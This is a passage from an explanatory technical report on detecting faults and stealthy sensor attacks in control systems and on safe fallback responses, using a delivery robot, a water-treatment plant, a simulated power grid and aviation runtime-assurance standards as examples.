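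Their longer report, *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (2016), therefore recommends that designers state a trust model, which lists the components that must be trustworthy for detection to work. This list also helps against accidental errors. For the robot, it would include the clock, the tyre size and the computer that runs the check. Engineers can then look for anything that affects both the expectation and the observation, such as the clock, and add a reference that doesn't depend on it.

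### Success at the wrong task

The researchers tested detectors on a room-sized water-treatment plant. One of its controllers keeps the water near pH 7 by switching an acid pump on above 7.05 and off below 6.95. If an operator entered 5.5 as the target instead of 7, the controller would hold the water near pH 5.5. The pump would run as commanded and the sensor would read correctly, so the residual would stay small, as it does when the delivery robot's planning software commands the wrong speed.

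Urbina and colleagues describe two other checks. One uses a second copy of the controller to test whether the commands are appropriate. This would reveal the wrong target only if the copy had its own, correct target. The other predicts the plant's future state and tests whether that state would violate a safety limit. In this plant, water with a pH below 5 damages the membranes and pipes, so a limit of 5 would be reasonable. But water at 5.5 would pass, because a safety limit excludes only dangerous states and many other states are also unwanted.

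A second record of the same intention can catch some mistakes. The delivery robot could compare the address in its instructions with the one on the parcel's label. This would reveal a copying error, but not that the customer had entered an old address, because both records would then show the old address.

Finding that mistake requires an outside audit, in which people check whether the result is what the customer wanted. The warehouse could call a random sample of customers and ask whether their parcels arrived. Comparing the robot's log with the order would not reveal the mistake, because both show the old address. If 1% of parcels go to the wrong address, 50 calls have about a 40% chance of finding at least one mistake, and 300 calls have a 95% chance. An audit comes too late for the parcels already lost. Asking the recipient to enter a code before the robot opens its lid would prevent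 the loss, but only if the code reached the right person.

### Small deviations that add up

An error can remain below the alarm threshold at every check and still become large over time. Suppose the robot calculates its position by adding up its measured speeds, and a faulty sensor makes every reading slightly wrong. Ignoring noise, the largest position errors that cause no alarm after $n$ checks are

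$$D_{\text{single}} = n\,\tau\,\Delta t, \qquad D_{\text{CUSUM}} = (n\,a + h)\,\Delta t$$

where $\tau$ is the single-sample threshold, $a$ and $h$ are the allowance and alarm level of the cumulative sum test, and $\Delta t$ is the time between checks. With a threshold of 0.06 metres per second, the single-sample test permits an error of 3.6 metres after one minute. The CUSUM, with an allowance of 0.01 and an alarm level of 0.10, permits only 0.61 metres. Without a fault, the two tests raise false alarms about equally often.

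The single-sample test permits a deviation of up to 0.06 at every check. The CUSUM permits less because it adds up deviations across checks. Once a fault has pushed the sum to just below the alarm level, later deviations can be no larger than the allowance on average without triggering an alarm.

A real fault would rarely stay exactly at these limits. To measure the worst case, Urbina and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and falsifies signals so that they stay below the threshold. A detector never catches such an attack, so they measured how far the attacker could move a critical quantity in a given time without an alarm, and compared this with the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it permits less movement for the same frequency of false alarms.

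### Tests on a water plant and a simulated power grid

In the first tests on the water plant's acidity controller, the researchers set a single-sample test and a CUSUM to the same false alarm probability of 1%. Both detected a false pH reading. Only the CUSUM raised an alarm when the acid pump kept running but its reported status was off. The CUSUM also easily detected several random falsifications.

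The monitor did much worse when the false readings stayed just below its threshold. With a linear state-space model, the pH could fall below 5 in less than three minutes without an alarm, compared with more than five minutes with the best nonlinear model. No model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely, so a better model only gave operators more time to notice the problem in some other way.

Another experiment used a water tank whose inlet closes when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres. The tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so it spills only if the reading is 0.3 metres too low. The single-sample test prevented a spill only with thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent. The CUSUM could prevent one with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval is a rough estimate, because the researchers recorded only eight hours of normal operation, enough for about three false alarms.

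The team also recorded data from a large U.S. water facility with more than 100 controllers. These recordings gave realistic false alarm rates, but falsifying signals in a working facility was unsafe, so the researchers calculated the possible drift. They used autoregressive models, which predict a signal from its own recent values. The CUSUM again permitted less drift than the single-sample test.

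Adding a second, strongly correlated signal to the model reduced the drift further. The researchers found 4,310 pairs of signals with highly significant correlations, so a facility may already have many sensors that can be checked against one another. The improvement assumes that only one signal in the pair is false.

In a simulated power grid, the researchers compared autoregressive models with linear state-space models, which also use the controller's commands. The controller had to keep the grid's frequency at 60 hertz while an actuator failed to follow its commands. The state-space models reduced the undetected frequency error roughly tenfold. An autoregressive model can be used to check only whether the frequency changes in a familiar way, whereas a state-space model can also be used to check whether it responds to the latest command. The CUSUM performed better with both kinds of model,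 except at settings sensitive enough to cause false alarms every few seconds.

These results favour cumulative tests in all three settings, but the best model depends on the process. The linear state-space model did well on the simulated grid but poorly on the plant's acidity, which responds to acid in a strongly nonlinear way. According to Urbina and colleagues, most earlier studies had used single-sample tests, and none had combined a simulation, a physical testbed and data from a working facility.

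### How a controller can limit the harm

In the grid simulation, the controller also affected how much damage an undetected fault could do. With a proportional controller, which responds only to the current error, the disobedient actuator could keep the frequency well above 60 hertz without triggering an alarm.

An integral controller also adds up past errors and increases its correction until the frequency returns to 60 hertz. The state-space model predicts the effect of this growing correction, so the actuator could avoid an alarm only by gradually ceasing to interfere. The final error was zero, but the temporary error could be large. In a real grid, a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators beyond repair.

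Integral control can't correct for an inaccurate sensor. If the frequency is 61 hertz but the sensor reads the target value of 60, the controller has no error to correct. The delivery robot's speed controller has the same limitation when the wheel sensor reads low.

### Calculating the largest undetected error

Whether an undetected error can grow forever depends on the machine. Without new interference, an error in the robot's estimated speed shrinks to 80% of its size by each new check and so dies out, while an error in its position remains until something corrects it. A small deviation in every reading can therefore cause only a limited speed error, but the position error can grow without limit.

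Murguia and Ruths calculated limits for machines in which errors die out. They used the squared distance that combines several sensors, with a single-sample threshold $\alpha$ and a CUSUM allowance $b$. In the long run, the ratio of the two limits on the estimation error is

$$\frac{\text{limit with the single-sample test}}{\text{limit with the CUSUM}} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{b}}$$

In the paper's simulated chemical reactor, $\alpha$ was 9.83 and $b$ was 6, so the single-sample test's limit was 1.28 times as high. The advantage depends on the settings. The paper states that the single-sample limit is at least twice as high for two sensors, the smallest practical allowance and false alarm rates from 10% down to 1%, but the paper's formula gives ratios from about 1.5 to 2.1.

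The formula doesn't include the CUSUM's alarm level. Raising that level to reduce false alarms permits extra error that dies out, while raising the allowance permits extra error for as long as the fault lasts.

*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) compares the largest estimation error in normal operation with the largest that false sensor readings can cause without triggering an alarm. Many safety controllers keep a margin for estimation errors, and if the undetected error can exceed that margin, the controller may fail to intervene when it should.

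The delivery robot's observer, which corrects its estimated speed by the residual multiplied by a gain, can illustrate the comparison. Suppose that bumps change the speed by at most 0.01 metres per second between checks, and that a healthy sensor is accurate to within 0.02. The threshold in each row is just high enough to prevent false alarms:

| Gain | Largest normal error (m/s) | Threshold (m/s) | Largest error without an alarm if readings are false (m/s) |
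|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.117 |
| 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.050 |

With a gain of 0.25, a safety margin based on normal errors would be less than a third of what the robot needs. A lower gain makes false readings less harmful but increases the normal error, because the robot also relies less on correct readings.

Engineers could instead widen the safety margin to 0.117, which would make the robot more cautious all the time. They could also lower the threshold. Halving it in the first row would reduce the undetected error to 0.083 but cause false alarms. Stafström and colleagues show that if a threshold causes no false alarms, it can guarantee that false readings are no worse than normal disturbances only under a condition that rarely holds. With a gain of 0.25, even a threshold of zero would not give this robot that guarantee. If the readings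 always matched the prediction, the observer would never correct its estimate, and bumps alone could cause an error of 0.05.

Engineers can calculate such limits from the machine's equations, the observer and the threshold, without predicting how the readings will go wrong. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) similarly measures harm by the range of states into which undetected falsifications could drive the system within a given time. Some falsifications will escape any version of the paper's detector. All these calculations assume that the model is accurate, so an error in the model can make the calculated limit too low.

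If errors don't die out, the machine needs some correct measurements to keep them bounded. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) therefore specifies which sensors could give false readings, and guarantees a bounded error only if the detector's equations remain stable when they do.

### What the remedies leave uncovered

No single remedy works for all four causes:

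| Remedy | Fault without a trace of its own | Shared error | Wrong desired state | Small deviations that add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sensor | Works if the fault and normal influences affect it differently | Works only if it doesn't share the error | Doesn't help | Reduces the drift if the sensor is correct |
| Independent reference | Works if the fault affects the quantity it measures | Works | Doesn't help if it measures only the state | Can correct the drift each time it is available |
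| Probing | Works if the response differs from a healthy one | Fails if the error affects the predicted and measured responses equally | Doesn't help | Can make a small fault easier to measure |
| Outside audit | Works once the fault affects the outcome | Works if auditors take their own measurements | Works if auditors know what people wanted | Often finds the problem only after it has caused harm |

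For example, the robot could correct its position whenever it passes a marker at a known location. With a marker every minute, the undetected position error under the CUSUM would stay at about 0.6 metres instead of growing throughout the trip. But if someone moves a marker, the robot will replace a good estimate with a bad one. A second marker nearby would reveal the inconsistency, unless the same person had moved both.

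Combining remedies can cover some of these gaps. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) uses a protected group of sensors as an independent reference to actively expose false readings that stay within a detector's tolerance. Engineers then have to trust the protected sensors, which must also measure enough to reveal the deviation. A protected thermometer, for example, would not help a robot that has lost track of its position.

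The robot has to test its emergency brake regularly, because it rarely uses the brake and neither an extra speed sensor nor an audit of deliveries will reveal a failure. With one test each morning, a failure that occurs at a random time will go undetected for an average of 12 hours.

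## From an alarm to a safe response

A correct alarm can still come too late for the response to work, or trigger a response that does more harm than the fault.

### A capable controller with a simple fallback

A delivery robot might use a neural network to steer because it copes with crowded pavements better than any program engineers could write by hand. But nobody can prove the network will never steer into someone. A program that only brakes in a straight line can't deliver parcels, but it is simple enough to test thoroughly. The Simplex architecture combines the two. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, 2021) traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and the idea of "using simplicity to control complexity" in aircraft to Sha in 2001.

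In the robot, the arrangement could work like this in every control cycle:

1. An input manager discards impossible sensor readings and checks the rest for consistency.
2. The neural network proposes a command, while the fallback keeps its braking command ready.
3. A monitor calculates whether the robot could still stop in time after following the network for one more cycle.
4. If it could, a switch passes the network's command to the motors. Otherwise, the switch passes on the braking command.
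5. When the path is clear again, the monitor can return control to the network.

The arrangement works only if the third step, switching to the fallback, happens while the fallback can still succeed. The standards organisation ASTM International describes this condition with two limits in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The outer limit marks the edge of safe behaviour, which for the robot is contact with an obstacle. The inner limit triggers the switch and must leave the fallback enough room to act. If the system crosses the outer limit, the arrangement has failed, even if the monitor raised an alarm. ModelPlex's controller monitor uses the same structure, with a switching condition derived from a proof.

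The monitor doesn't need to know how the main controller works, so the controller can be a person. The US Air Force's F-16s have an automatic system of this kind to prevent crashes into the ground. In its general description of such systems, ASTM treats the pilot as the unproven controller, since a pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. An autopilot takes over only when impact is imminent, so pilots can still fly low on purpose. It steers the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

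The arrangement protects the system only where both a monitor and a fallback work. ASTM writes this as

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

where $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of conditions in which fallback $i$ can keep the system safe, and $D_{M_j}$ is the set in which monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour. If the robot's monitor works only in daylight and its brakes are strong enough only for slopes of up to 8%, the robot has protection only in daylight on slopes of up to 8%. The standard requires designers to keep the system within these conditions.

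### How much space an alarm needs

Suppose that the robot's camera freezes while it drives at 1.0 metre per second, so the network keeps steering by an old image. The monitor needs 1.0 second to detect the fault, and the system needs another 0.2 seconds to switch to the fallback. Braking at 0.5 metres per second squared then takes 1.0 metre. With $v$ for the speed and $b$ for the braking power, the free space that the robot needs when the fault begins is

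$$d = v\,(T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{switch}}) + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 1.0 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 \text{ metres}$$

If an obstacle is exactly 2.2 metres away, the outcome depends on when the alarm comes:

| Time from fault to alarm (s) | Distance left when braking starts (m) | Speed at the obstacle (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The alarm after two seconds is correct but useless, because the robot reaches the obstacle at full speed just as the brakes come on.

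Engineers can't use the average detection delay in this calculation. If the average is 1.0 second, many alarms take longer, and each of those could end in a collision. If 99% of alarms come within 2.5 seconds, allowing for that delay requires 3.7 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act physically, also warns against relying on averages and recommends analysing the whole path from sensor to actuator, including old data, missed deadlines and network delays. ASTM requires designers to account for all the time from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

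Driving more slowly reduces both the distance covered before braking and the braking distance. The robot needs 0.85 metres to stop from 0.5 metres per second, but 4.05 metres from 1.5 metres per second. If it can see only 1.5 metres ahead in fog, it can drive at no more than about 0.76 metres per second.

The robot needs more space when an obstacle is moving towards it. A person walking towards it at 1.0 metre per second covers 3.2 metres during the 1.2-second delay and the two seconds of braking, so the robot needs 5.4 metres to stop before they meet. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) account for the distance an obstacle can travel towards a simulated delivery robot. They calculate this distance from an assumed maximum obstacle speed and add a buffer because information about obstacles arrives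 one time step late. If an obstacle exceeds the assumed speed, the robot brakes too late, so a monitor also checks whether obstacles stay within it.

### Choosing a response

A frozen camera calls for braking, but a slightly weak motor doesn't. The main options differ in how quickly they reduce the danger and in what can go wrong:

| Response | When it is suitable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
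| Log the event | The evidence is weak and there is no immediate danger | Nobody reads the log while the fault grows |
| Warn a person | The decision needs judgement and there is time for it | The person responds too late or ignores the warning |
| Slow down | The robot is less certain of its surroundings than usual | The fault remains, and the robot may block others |
| Retry or restart | The fault is probably temporary | The first attempt may already have worked, or each attempt may cause wear |
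| Switch to a backup | Another sensor or program can do the same job | The backup may have the same fault |
| Stop | The robot can stand still safely | Stopping may itself cause harm |
| Hand over control | A person is ready and has enough information and time | Nobody is really in control during the handover |

Logging can be the right response even when the system does something its designers never saw in tests. Rushby points out that such behaviour may be an error or merely the result of a situation that the tests left out. If the second is more likely, a log helps engineers improve the tests, while an unnecessary repair could cause a new problem.

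Retrying works best when something changes between attempts. Rushby suggests that if a sensor reading makes a program divide by zero, the program can alter the reading slightly or use the previous one. Even a backup with identical software can help, since its sensors and memory usually differ a little from those of the failed unit. The autopilot on the Boeing 777 near Perth, for example, could have switched to a different source of air data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting retries, because each one can add wear, delay and work for people.

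Handing over control takes time. If a remote operator needs ten seconds to understand the situation, the robot travels ten metres in that time at 1.0 metre per second. It should therefore stop first if it can do so safely. The framework recommends telling the operator the current state, the hazard, the task, the system's limits, the available actions and the time left. The system should also record whether the operator has accepted control. Otherwise, the operator and the robot's software may each wait for the other to act.

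### When stopping is dangerous

An aeroplane that shuts down its engines in flight will soon have to land, wherever it is. A walking robot may fall if its motors stop, and a robot arm that freezes while holding a hot pan may burn someone. Even the delivery robot shouldn't stop on a tram track. For such cases, the framework recommends a "minimum-risk" response that depends on the machine and the task, such as moving away slowly, putting down a load or holding a stable position.

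Aircraft designers have several alternatives to stopping. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot with two layers of fallback. A simpler, trusted function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can switch off the autopilot or take the controls at any time.

The German Aerospace Center chose a harsher fallback for an uncrewed cargo aircraft. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight to keep it from reaching a populated area. This would be unacceptable with passengers on board, but the aircraft carries only cargo over unpopulated land, so losing it is the smaller risk.

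Moving can be as dangerous as stopping, as when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Choosing a safe response therefore depends on correctly diagnosing what went wrong.

### Combining several monitors

One monitor rarely covers every hazard. The robot might have separate monitors for its distance to obstacles, its battery temperature and its location on the map. If the battery overheats on a tram track, the temperature monitor recommends stopping, but the location monitor recommends driving on.

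ASTM requires an arbitrator to resolve such conflicts by selecting exactly one source of commands, so the brake and the neural network can't both control the motors. When several fallbacks are available, the standard requires an order of priority and suggests choosing the one with the least risk. For the robot, the least risky fallback is probably to drive off the track for three seconds and then stop.

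Voting suits monitors that measure the same thing, such as three that estimate the distance to one obstacle. It doesn't suit the battery and tram-track monitors, because both can be right. When only one monitor can detect a hazard, a majority that finds no reason to stop is weak evidence that the hazard is absent. Nagarajan and colleagues list conflicts between multiple monitors and fallbacks as a problem that needs more research.

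The rule for activating a backup can be wrong too. On the Airbus A340 whose fuel pumps never received their commands, two computers could send them. Both had known faults, and the one that seemed healthier was in control. Rushby explains that the backup systems stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. Testing whether the pumps were responding would have been more useful than relying on the computers' reports about themselves.

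### When the monitor fails

A monitor with old data may approve a dangerous command. If its distance reading is half a second old, a robot approaching an obstacle at one metre per second is already half a metre closer than the reading indicates. The monitor must then require a measured distance of 2.7 metres instead of 2.2. If each reading has a timestamp, the monitor can correct for the delay and treat readings that are too old as missing.

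Thresholds can be wrong even with perfect data. The robot with worn brakes in the earlier braking check needs 2.45 metres to stop, so a monitor with a limit of 2.2 metres reacts too late.

A crashed monitor raises no alarms, which can look like normal operation. One remedy is a watchdog, a separate timer that applies the brakes unless the monitor sends a signal at regular intervals. The signal should show that the monitor has checked fresh data, because a program can keep sending "all clear" after its sensor input has frozen. Emergency braking should also work without a network, because a monitor in the warehouse can't trigger it when the connection fails.

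Even a monitor that works as designed can fail in practice if it raises more alerts than operators can check. Suppose one operator supervises 60 robots, each of which raises one false alarm an hour. If each alarm takes 45 seconds to check, the operator spends 45 minutes of every hour on false alarms. With 100 robots, the false alarms from each hour would take 75 minutes to check, so real alarms would have to wait. Sending only urgent alarms to the operator would help, as would letting the robots recheck minor ones themselves.

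### A deadline for every condition

Many of these problems arise because engineers specify when an alarm should occur but not what should follow. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying five things for every monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who resolves the event. For the delivery robot, the list might include:

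| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Who resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera image is recent | Age of the latest image, 10 times a second | 0.3 seconds | Start braking within 0.2 seconds | Remote operator, before the robot drives on |
| The motor has its normal strength | Cumulative sum of the speed residuals, 10 times a second | 0.10 metres per second | Slow down within 5 seconds | Technician, at the end of the trip |
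| The battery has enough charge to return | Predicted charge on arrival, every 10 seconds | 20% | Turn back within 1 minute | Dispatcher, who reassigns the parcel |

The deadline for responding to a fault depends on the danger it poses. A robot with a frozen camera may hit something within seconds, but one with a weak motor can usually finish its trip.

Some requirements also can't be monitored without a deadline. A rule that fuel pumps must eventually run can't be broken during a flight, because the pumps could always start later. This is why Rushby's rule for the A340 includes a limit of one hour.

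The framework also recommends monitoring gradual changes, such as more frequent replanning or human correction. A single instance may be harmless, but a rising number can show that the safety margin is shrinking.

### What aviation and road-vehicle rules require

ASTM approved the current version of its aviation standard, F3269-21, in July 2021. It applies mainly to uncrewed aircraft with functions that don't meet the usual aerospace development standards, including functions based on machine learning. Designers who follow it must continuously monitor the function or the aircraft, define the threshold that triggers the fallback, and ensure that the system detects and handles failures of the monitor, switch and fallback. The standard only recommends keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate and preventing the system from switching rapidly back and forth. It isn't a law, but ASTM expects it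 to help manufacturers gain approval for functions that are difficult to certify by traditional methods.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted rules for fully driverless systems in road vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road.

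This monitoring shows manufacturers and authorities how automated vehicles perform after they go on sale. Unlike a monitor that applies the brakes, it usually can't prevent the accident it records, but it can prevent later ones. The rules also address the vehicle's immediate response to failures. Amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle regulations, mention descriptions of how an automated system responds, for example with a fallback, redundant parts or fewer automated functions.

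The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the parties to the underlying agreement on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. The forum also considered a parallel Global Technical Regulation. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that proposal includes similar monitoring after vehicles go on sale.

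The details of a reporting rule determine which failures are reported. In April 2026 the engineering organisation SAE commented on a draft requirement to report vehicles that fail to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a safe stop, when they need to. According to the proposal's entry in GlobalAutoRegs, the draft did not require a report if a vehicle reached that condition but stopped in an unsafe place. Under that item, a car that stopped on a tram track might not have to be reported. The adopted text may differ.

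The European Union has separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The regulation dates from August 2022, and its current consolidated version is from 24 March 2026.

### Counting prevented accidents and completed tasks

A detection rate doesn't show how many accidents a monitor prevents. The simulated deer crossing, for example, measured only the time available to brake.

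Panthi and Abdelfattah counted completed tasks as well as alarms when they tested software agents, so they could see that a warning alone didn't help. An equivalent test for robots and vehicles would connect the monitor to the fallback and count collisions and completed trips with and without this setup.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a measure for such tests, though it reports no results of its own. The safe-success rate is the share of runs in which the system completes its task without an unacceptable violation:

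$$\text{SSR} = \frac{N(\text{task completed and no unacceptable violation})}{N(\text{all runs})}$$

If a robot knocks someone over on the way to delivering its parcel, the run doesn't count as a safe success, even though the robot completed the task. A robot that stops and abandons the delivery has failed safely.

For example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 trips would end in a collision without a monitor. The monitor detects 18 of these cases, but six of its alarms come too late. It also raises 49 false alarms. The result depends on what the robot does after stopping:

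| Outcome | No monitor | Every alarm ends the trip | The robot checks again after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered safely | 980 | 931 | 976 |
| Necessary stop, no collision | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Trip abandoned unnecessarily | 0 | 49 | 4 |
| Collision | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Safe-success rate | 98.0% | 93.1% | 97.6% |

The monitor detects 90% of the dangerous cases but prevents only 60% of the collisions. Ending the trip at every alarm also causes 49 failed deliveries. Checking again prevents 45 of those failures without causing more collisions, as long as the second check doesn't classify a real danger as a false alarm.

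The safe-success rate is highest without a monitor, even though that option has the most collisions. The rate counts an abandoned delivery the same as a collision, since neither is a safe success. The table also doesn't show severity: a robot that bumps into a bin at 0.3 metres per second and one that hits a child at full speed would each add one collision. The framework therefore recommends reporting all the outcomes and the severity of each violation alongside the rate.
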